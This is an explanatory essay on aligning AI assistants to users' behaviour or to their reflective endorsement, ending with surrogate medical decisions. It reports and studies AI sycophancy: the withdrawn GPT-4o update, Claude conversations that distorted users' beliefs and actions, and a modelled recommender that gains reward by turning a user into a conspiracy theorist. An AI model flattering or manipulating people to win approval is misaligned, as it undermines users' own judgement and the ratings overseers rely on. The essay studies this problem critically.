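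The arithmetic reply is good enough for most practical purposes, because Ruth can reasonably stop reflecting when more thought would probably not change her mind. However, she may have started from false information, and rechecking her reasoning will not reveal that. Satisfaction is a worse test, since she may be satisfied only because she is too tired to want to change anything.

Watson suggested that a person's point of view consists of her judgements about what is most worth doing. But according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he later conceded that people freely do things they do not judge best. Ruth could believe an omelette is the better choice and still order the curry without any inner struggle.

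Frankfurt's model also requires ambivalent people to take sides, which may be bad for them. Peeters recounts David Velleman's discussion of the Rat Man, a patient of Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thought the patient became ill from trying to disown the hatred, rather than from the conflict itself. So an assistant that helps Ruth decide to cook should not try to convince her that her wish for an hour on the sofa isn't really hers.

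### Approval before and after a nudge

Someone who designs a canteen or a pension scheme usually has to predict what people would approve of. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options, should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, explains when this test works. In his examples, Edna has been meaning to join her employer's pension plan, so she is glad when the employer enrols her automatically. Ted wishes he did not smoke and is glad when graphic warnings on the packet make him quit. Both would have approved of the nudge beforehand and still approve of it afterwards.

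The test is less helpful for Mary, who has no settled view about health insurance. She prefers whichever plan she starts on, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Since she would approve either way, a planner cannot use her approval to choose between them. Sunstein accepts this and thinks the planner then has to consider her welfare directly.

In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) doubts that a person's approval is stable even after the nudge. In his example, a doctor draws Thomas's attention to the benefits of an operation, and he agrees to it. Shortly before surgery, he looks at a website that stresses the risks, and he may then wish he had refused. Ruth's assistant has the same difficulty, because her answer depends on when she is asked and what she has just been looking at.

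Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replied that this set the bar very low, and that Sunstein had first told respondents that many others believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He suggested counting how many people accept a restraint when offered one. A British betting firm had a "panic button" that let its 2.7 million online customers temporarily lock themselves out of their accounts. They locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. The share over a year could be much higher, and many gamblers who would like to stop may never press the button. Still, pressing it is better evidence of endorsement than agreeing with a survey question.

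### Advice from a better-informed self

An influential source of idealised endorsement in moral philosophy is Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), which argues that there are facts about what is good for a person. Railton imagines Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons faultlessly about how to achieve his aims. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie.

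The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) shows why it matters exactly what we ask about a fully informed person's wants. Suppose that what is good for Ruth were whatever a fully informed Ruth would want for herself. A fully informed Ruth would know every recipe and have no use for a cookery book, so a cookery book could never be good for the real Ruth. Railton avoids this mistake by asking what the fully informed Ruth would want the real Ruth to want, given the real Ruth's situation.

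In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) used a similar idea to decide what an extremely powerful AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that they agree.

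Yudkowsky describes three things that make a volition harder to work out. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short, but he might need years of education to accept some other conclusions. "Spread" means that the result could come out in several ways, as we would expect with a constructed preference. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

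A short-distance volition is close to what we predict a person would endorse if they knew the missing facts. Yudkowsky thinks people helping their friends should extrapolate no further than this, because they do it unreliably and are too inclined to meddle. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would let the AI extrapolate further, but he wanted uncertainty to count more heavily against its reasons for acting than against its reasons for holding back. By that rule, a vague guess that a wiser Ruth would regret a year-long meal-kit contract might justify not signing her up, but an equally vague guess that she would love it would not justify signing her up.

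### Whether the informed self has any authority

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. To rank the lives open to Ruth, the informed Ruth would have to know what each is like from the inside. But knowing one life can change how another feels. Someone who remembers a dozen other lives can't experience the contentment of a person who has never left her village. The informed Ruth could live one life, forget it, live the next, and finally remember them all, but it is not clear why memories gathered this way would give a fair comparison. Sobel also worries that she might regard Ruth's ordinary life much as Ruth would regard life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead.

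Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Full information might change Ruth so much that her informed self's advice would be like a stranger's. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes another part of the objection, which is that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, but her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with those. If Ruth's motives mostly favour the sofa, a fully informed adviser who shares them may just favour it too. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives, so the adviser would also share her ideals. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much weight the ideals should get.

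Railton's defenders can reply that the adviser is not a separate authority, because facts about the actual person determine what the adviser would want. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of his essays, emphasises this point. Lonnie-Plus recommends water because of the state of Lonnie's body and because Lonnie already wants to feel better. This reply is convincing when a person has a clear aim and lacks a fact, but much less convincing when the question is what to aim at, such as whether Ruth should care about being someone who cooks.

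An assistant can avoid much of this dispute by idealising only a little. If Ruth is about to order and doesn't know that delivery will take 90 minutes, the assistant can tell her and see what she says, without having to imagine what she would want if she knew everything.

### Whether a consistent preference lies underneath

Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this assumes that everyone contains a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would reason.

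They illustrate the problem with Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a canteen counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited information, attention, reasoning ability and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But those facts may not settle which is better overall, and he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front. If he follows it, he makes no error of reasoning, so correcting all of Joe's mistakes would not reveal a consistent preference between cake and fruit.

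Infante and colleagues also cite an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we still can't tell whether the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake. Ruth's answers on Sunday and Thursday raise the same problem. She is rested on Sunday, but that may not make Sunday's answer more reliable, because a rested person may forget how much she will need a rest.

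The critics accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as buying the same electricity at a higher price. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended a wider use of purified preferences that does not rely on an inner agent. When a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every one, her own concerns and beliefs are enough to show that she would prefer to skip the next if she were fully rational. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked, but they did not accept his defence.

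Hausman's example is persuasive because nearly all of the woman's attitudes point the same way, while Ruth's do not. Ruth could make her attitudes consistent either by cooking more often or by giving up the wish to cook, and consistency alone does not favour either option.

### When a new life changes the standard

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices that change the person who makes them. Suppose you could become a vampire. All your friends who have done it love it, but they say you can't understand what it is like until you try. Paul argues that having a first child can be similar. It may teach parents something they could not have learned by imagining it, and may also change what they care about. A woman who now values quiet evenings might endorse parenthood afterwards because it has changed her values, but she might also endorse being childless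 if she never has a child.

This is a problem for all three versions. Before the choice, she cannot endorse parenthood on the basis of what it is like. A prediction that she will approve later does not show that she should choose it now, and her fully informed self would already have had the experience that changes people. She could ask parents or look at surveys of their wellbeing, but Paul thinks that deciding on such evidence alone would mean setting aside her own point of view. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. Richard Pettigrew argues that people can weigh the values of their present and future selves together. That makes the choice easier to describe, but she still has to decide how much her future self should count.

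Hardship can change values too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is one a person forms in response to a lack of options. Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India, without a reliable supply of clean water, who did not complain because they had never known anything better. They might sincerely have said that they were content.

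More information would help some of these women but perhaps not all. An idealised self inherits the actual person's motives, which deprivation may also have shaped. Some philosophers therefore also require self-respect and trust in one's own judgement, since a person who thinks she deserves little may reason carefully from that assumption. Nussbaum relies on a list of things that every human life should include. This lets her condemn deprivation that its victims accept, but it means endorsement is no longer the only standard.

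Not every preference formed under constraint should be dismissed. Elster himself distinguished the fox's unconscious adjustment from a deliberate decision to want what one can have. Elizabeth Barnes has warned that when many disabled people say they are happy as they are, others too readily explain this away as adaptation. Where possible, a better test is to provide the missing option and see whether the preference lasts. If Ruth has spent years in flats without a proper kitchen and says she doesn't care for cooking, we would learn more from giving her a good kitchen for a month than from theorizing about her childhood.

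### What makes reflection count

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies to Watson's regress into two groups. Structural accounts focus on how a person's desires fit together now, while procedural accounts focus on how she came to endorse them. Procedural accounts handle brainwashing better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning without relying on the idea of self-government that the account is supposed to explain.

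A proposal in AI alignment called legitimate deliberation approaches this through trust. ("Legitimate" here describes good reasoning, not the standing to act for someone.) It begins with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle:

P_now(*x*, given that P_later(*x*) = *p*) = *p*

If Ruth learned that next month she would be 80% sure that cooking is worth the effort, she should be 80% sure now. So her confidence today should equal the average of what she expects it to be later. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up 80% sure or 40% sure, she should be 60% sure now.

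People have good reasons to break this rule. They forget things, and they should not defer to a future self who will be drunk or exhausted. An AI that trusted all later judgements equally would be dangerous. Suppose an assistant expects a 40% chance that Ruth will approve of meal kits after a fair discussion, and a 90% chance after a slanted one. If it gives both kinds of approval the same weight, it has an incentive to slant the discussion. Giving no weight to approval it obtained by slanting removes that incentive. The proposal is therefore to train AI systems to trust future feedback only as far as the reasoning behind it is good.

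Someone still has to decide what good reasoning is. The proposal assumes that no simple definition will cover every kind of manipulation, and that people and AI systems will have to improve their standards together. Others doubt that this process would lead to a single set of standards. People disagree about what counts as manipulation, and two groups that start with slightly different standards might end up rejecting each other's conclusions.

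We also can't just ask a person afterwards whether she minds how she was persuaded. John Christman's account of autonomy uses a test of this kind, which is whether she would have resisted the process that formed her desire if she had been paying attention to it. The test works against a salesman whose tricks become obvious once explained, but a thorough enough manipulation would also make her approve of being manipulated. Sunstein raises the extreme case himself by quoting the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

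A partial remedy is to let Ruth set the rules before the reflection starts. Yudkowsky sets a similar condition when he says that a person's volition should take into account only the desires she would want it to. On a quiet Sunday, Ruth could tell the assistant to show her what she has spent and how tired she said she was, but not to mention her mother. If the assistant's maker earns a commission on takeaways, she could also have it use a list of questions written by someone else. She might choose her rules badly, but they would not be chosen by a company with an interest in the answer. Without such protection, an assistant could steer her by following up only the remarks that favour a particular answer, as a counsellor can through selective reinforcement, and she would sincerely endorse the result.

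### Three verdicts on Thursday's dinner

The three versions can lead to different conclusions about Ruth even when her behaviour and her mood stay the same. In every row of this table she has ordered in on eight evenings out of ten, and it is half past six on Thursday.

| What else is true of Ruth | Actual endorsement | Predicted endorsement | Idealised endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says she wants to cook more but has never thought it through | No verdict | Takeaway | Unknown |
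| Last Sunday she went through her spending and decided to cook on weeknights | Cook | Takeaway | Probably cook |
| She made the same decision, but she has an iron deficiency that nobody has noticed | Cook | Takeaway | Takeaway tonight, and a blood test soon |

In the first case, the assistant can predict Ruth's answer to a question about dinner, but it has little basis for guessing what she would conclude after looking at her bank statement.

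In the second case, she has thought about it and decided, and would probably still say "curry" if the assistant asked. That answer might be a lapse or a change of mind. If the assistant reminded her of Sunday's figures and she then chose the curry anyway, her choice would more plausibly be a reconsidered decision, though tiredness could still explain much of it.

The third case resembles Lonnie's. Ruth thinks she lacks willpower, but she is ill, and a fully informed Ruth would tell her to rest and see a doctor. The assistant can't consult that fully informed Ruth. But if the actual Ruth has been telling it for months that she is exhausted, it can point this out, and she can reconsider her dinners once she has the test results.

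## Should AI be aligned to behaviour or to reflective endorsement?

Suppose two companies offer Ruth an assistant. One trains its assistant to make her accept its suggestions, give them a thumbs-up and keep using the app. The other trains its assistant to do what she would approve of if she knew the relevant facts and thought it over.

Both companies need a target they can measure for millions of users. The target should still work on evenings when Ruth acts against her own judgement, and the assistant shouldn't be able to score better on it by changing what she wants. Somebody also has to decide the unclear cases, and who does so matters a good deal.

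### The case for behaviour

Behaviour is much easier to measure. Ruth's assistant can record every order without asking her, but it has to talk to her to find out what she endorses, and probably again a few weeks later. Orders also cost her money, so she is less likely to place one for the sake of appearances than to say "I want to cook more" because it sounds good.

The more serious argument for behaviour is that it leaves Ruth with the power to correct the assistant, which she can do by acting differently. If the assistant instead serves what she would endorse on reflection, the company can override her objections by claiming that a better-informed Ruth would agree with it.

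An assistant's designers might believe home cooking is good for people and have it hide the takeaway button on Thursdays. When Ruth complains, they put it down to tiredness, and they may sincerely think they are serving her deeper wishes. A company that earned commission on takeaways could equally argue that a rested Ruth would see her time is too valuable to spend cooking. Either claim would be hard to prove wrong, because nobody can ask the better-informed Ruth. The risk that designers will mistake or pass off their own preferences as hers is greatest for idealised endorsement and smallest for actual endorsement, which only Ruth can give.

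Designers still make choices when they align AI to behaviour, though. They pick the assumptions needed to infer preferences from behaviour, and they decide whether success means Ruth accepting a suggestion, finishing the meal, or still using the app in a year. Ruth is less likely to notice these decisions, because the company can tell her that it only gives her what she chose.

### The case for endorsement

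The best argument for endorsement is that people sometimes want help against their own later choices. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

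An assistant that always follows Alice's latest choice can't give her the help she asked for. One that serves her endorsed preferences has a reason to take her earlier request seriously, because she made it while thinking about her health. It still has to work out whether her new request is a lapse or a change of mind, and it could get this wrong.

In a second version of the story, the company trains the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt, and she is truly satisfied. The assistant has succeeded as measured by her behaviour and ratings, but the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified. Those who favour endorsement can reply that manipulated approval doesn't count, but then someone has to judge which approval was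 manipulated.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a company can go wrong by trusting users' immediate reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model because of the users' response.

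OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. However, user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it discovered the problem. Someone who favours aligning AI to behaviour could reasonably say that the company had looked at too little behaviour, over too short a time.

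Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Values here means lasting principles, which excludes desires such as a craving for curry.

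They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs by persuading her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her to put economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really hold that view. It could also distort her action, if she asks it to draft a public comment and submits one that misstates her position.

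A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. For value judgements, "none" means the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. In a severe case, the user systematically hands moral questions to the AI and might say, "I only trust your ethical guidance."

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a grade of "mild" would count as agreement whether the human chose "none" or "moderate".

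The table gives the rates of severe potential from Anthropic's summary of the study. The approval ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations and cover both moderate and severe cases. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted a message she had sent.

| What the AI might distort | Severe potential | Users' approval | Approval where distortion apparently happened |
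|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but mild ones occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

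Many of the regrets concerned messages to partners, former partners and relatives. People asked Claude what to write, sent it, and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". An assistant judged by behaviour would have wrongly learned that these messages were what people wanted, because they had asked for them and sent them.

However, the fall in approval is partly a result of the method. The graders often identified distorted value judgements and actions from the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to add a thumbs-up. A person who sent Claude's message and was pleased with it would probably not appear in the last column. The study therefore shows that some people regret what they approved of, but not how often. Signs of a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations,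 but the true rate is probably higher because many people who regret a message never tell Claude.

High ratings don't prove that users were mistaken either. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and deferring to others is often sensible. The researchers also couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

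The first row of the table is a problem for endorsement too. People who had apparently come to believe false things, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, kept rating their conversations highly, and most expressed no regret. Asking them again a month later might not help unless they had learned the truth by then. Reflective endorsement therefore has to include being informed, which is the hardest part for a company to check with a survey.

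Companies seldom train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering answers and used the reward model to select from up to 32 answers to each. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the reward model neither discouraged such answers nor favoured them the way users seemed to.

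Social media companies face a similar choice between showing people what they click on and showing them what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but might have shown people more posts they agreed with.

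A company could also delay its questions until people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, approximated this by showing evaluators simulated consequences of an AI's advice before asking them to rate it. A model trained on these ratings helped people achieve their goals better than one trained on immediate ratings. Simulation makes hindsight practical to use in training, but only for consequences it predicts correctly, and it probably predicts simple practical outcomes better than social ones such as a damaged friendship.

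### Preferences an AI can change

Another weakness of later ratings is that the assistant may have changed the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the AI's actions alter a person's state of mind, which determines how she scores each action.

In their main example, Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. In each round, the system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Before he is converted, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Afterwards, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more.

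Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time. Over *n* rounds, leaving him alone earns 10*n* points, and showing him conspiracy theories every time earns

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200

Over two rounds, leaving him alone scores 20 points and converting him scores 0. Converting him is better over three rounds, with 100 points against 30, and its advantage keeps growing with more rounds.

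Making the system plan only one step ahead encourages clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that planned further ahead would account for that loss of trust, so planning one step ahead may be less safe than it seems.

Using only Bob's final opinion is worse, because converting him then scores higher after a single round, with 100 points compared to 10 for not converting him. Carroll and colleagues think language models are usually trained in a similar way, since raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

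Using Bob's original opinion would protect him if he started out as ordinary Bob. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to win him back if he began to doubt them. Serving someone's original wishes can also change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving that original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

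Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count.

| Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays over three or more rounds |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays immediately |
| The person at the start | Keeps Bob as he was, even if he has doubts, and makes Derek a poet |
| The person he would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping him to improve on that, and can still make Derek a poet |
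| The person at each moment, but the AI must not affect how he changes | Usually allows only inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Encourages clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version he could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

So some rules reward the AI for influencing people, while others block changes that they might welcome. A rule can also do both.

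Another example shows why a cleverer formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even on future evenings when she will be tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Most people would want to protect Bob from the conspiracy theories, but many would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores and how they change has to treat the two cases alike.

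Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples with invented numbers, which prove that each rule can fail but not that it often does. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

Both targets offered to Ruth have this problem. An assistant trained on her behaviour serves whatever preferences she has at the time, and can gain by making her easier to please. A company that measures her endorsement has to choose when to ask her. If it asks on Sunday and holds her to the answer, it may block a change she would welcome. If it asks next month, the assistant has had four weeks to influence her. Endorsement has an advantage only if the company can recognise and discard approval that the assistant obtained unfairly, which it can't do from the scores alone.

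### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran criticise the last rule in the table because doing nothing always passes it, so it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, but suggest that if a system can't do anything that is clearly good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever their designers do, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In "Constructive Alignment", the AI pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing within five constraints. For Ruth, these would mean that the assistant must not

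- put her immediate wants, goals and values into much greater conflict
- lead her somewhere that she regrets when she looks back
- shift her preferences too far or too fast
- make factual errors that affect her preferences worse
- close off her options when it is unsure what she wants.

The constraint on regret uses Ruth's opinion at the end, so by itself it would allow an assistant to do what Alice's did and soothe her into approving. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this. It compares her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no assistant:

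sum over time of the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline ≤ *B*

where *B* is the most influence the designers will allow.

Suppose we could score Ruth's interest in cooking out of 100, and that it would stay at 60 without the assistant. If the assistant's remarks lower it to 58, 55 and 51 over three weeks, the distances of 2, 5 and 9 add up to 16, which exceeds a limit *B* of 12. But suppose the assistant instead teaches her a quick recipe that raises her interest to 65, where it stays for ten weeks. The total is then 50, so a change that she likes counts far more against the limit than one that discourages her.

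Kanwal and Tran say they are mainly concerned about influence that leaves people worse off, but this formula counts all influence equally. They add another limit meant to control the speed of change. As written, it caps the distance at any one time, so it would forbid a slow change of 20 points and allow a sudden one of 5.

The result also depends on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They acknowledge that having no AI is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They present the five constraints as value choices that others could make differently, and they have not tested the constraints on anyone.

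The constraint on factual errors looks the most useful. It would count against an assistant that encouraged someone's delusions, even if she approved both at the time and a year later. Neither her behaviour nor a simple survey of her endorsement would count against it. The constraint works only where there is reliable evidence about the facts, so it could stop an assistant from exaggerating the cost of vegetables but not from telling Ruth that her evenings are too precious to spend chopping them.

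### Norms for the role

The third target is a set of norms suited to an AI's role, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe for a general-purpose assistant. They think a good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision without trying to optimise her life. It respects her values, lets them change, and considers other people too.

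Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI companies already do something like this. When raters compare two answers, the instructions usually ask which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would like to receive. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard for good answers, even though companies describe the method as learning human preferences.

Roles help explain why Bob and Diana seem so different. People who sign up with a personal trainer expect to be pushed when they are tired, but nobody signs up to a video site to have it replace their beliefs. The scores don't capture these expectations. Norms can also be easier to check than endorsement. A company can count how often its assistant placed an order without asking, but it has no record of what a fully informed Ruth would have said.

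Even so, applying the norms raises much of the original difficulty again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to let people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways and to avoid manipulating them. The assistant then has to know which changes are acceptable, and they concede that it is not obvious how to tell. The assistant's role may not determine what it should do about Alice either. A waiter would bring her the burger, while a dietitian would remind her what she had asked for. An AI assistant might do both jobs, and people have had little time to develop customs for it.

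Who writes the norms also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society has to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. They suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to when those affected by an AI have not reached an agreement. This is close to idealised endorsement applied to a whole society, and it gives a company the same opportunity to claim that people would agree with it if they thought about it properly. A company could also define the assistant's role to suit itself, by calling its product a "shopping companion" whose job is to encourage shopping.

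Norms therefore leave the problem unsolved but make it easier to handle. They can be public and apply to every user, and people can argue about them before the assistant acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes, which seems right. Ruth and her mother may never agree whether cooking is worth the effort, but they could both object to an assistant that secretly hides the takeaway button.

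A norm doesn't specify what Ruth would like for dinner, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Behaviour and endorsement are both more useful as evidence of those preferences than as targets for alignment. Ruth's orders are good enough for guessing which curry to suggest. If she has thought about her habits and decided to change them, that decision should count for more than another week of the same orders, because it is her own judgement of those orders. The designers' prediction of what she would decide should count for much less, and she should be able to see it and reject it.

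The norms would also have to cover times when Ruth's resolve weakens. If she decided on Sunday to cook and asks for a curry on Thursday, one reminder seems helpful, but a reminder every night would be nagging. Her orders won't show how many reminders are too many, since she might give in to the nagging and cook.

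## What do doctors do when a patient cannot say what they want?

Ruth's assistant can ask her what she wants for dinner, but doctors often have to act on the preferences of patients they cannot ask. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. She survived, but lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

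### The usual order of standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the order that most lawyers and ethicists accept. The patient's advance directive comes first, meaning the instructions she gave while still able to decide, such as "Do not prolong my life if I enter persistent vegetative state". Without one, the surrogate, who decides for the patient, should choose what she would have chosen in these circumstances. This is called substituted judgement. If nobody knows enough about her values to do that, the surrogate should choose what is in her best interests. In practice, this has usually meant what a reasonable person would want, such as freedom from pain.

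Substituted judgement is a form of predicted endorsement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides it into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that acting on that decision is right. Better predictions help only with the first part.

Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, the surrogate is the person the patient appointed or, failing that, usually a relative. The doctor should consult an ethics committee if the family cannot agree, as in S's case, or if the surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have wanted or mainly serves the surrogate. In an emergency with no surrogate available, the code allows doctors to start treatment without consent, but they should seek consent to continue as soon as they can.

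This order works less well for patients who are conscious but whose values have changed. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. When she develops it years later, she no longer holds that conviction and cares mainly about her family. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow her earlier wishes, because she can no longer run her life by her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks her present wishes have authority as long as she still values things, even if she needs help to act on them. Perfectly predicting what her earlier self would say could not settle this disagreement.

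### How well relatives predict

Most people leave no advance directive, and the directives that exist often don't cover what happens, so decisions often fall to surrogates. To test how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in imagined situations, then ask their surrogates to guess the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably not wake up, and the surrogate has to guess whether she would want doctors to try to restart her heart if it stopped.

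Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a similar median of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. One of its studies, from 1994 with 50 patient-surrogate pairs, is more encouraging about discussion. Surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were 29% more accurate on average.

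These percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly, but they would have got 97.5% by guessing "yes" for everyone. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

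Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one of the study's four scenarios, patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, and kappa was only 0.18. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the four scenarios, so they had almost no ability to tell which patients wanted something different from the rest.

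Surrogates may make mistakes even when they try to follow the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some mistakes come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurate any prediction based on their past can be.

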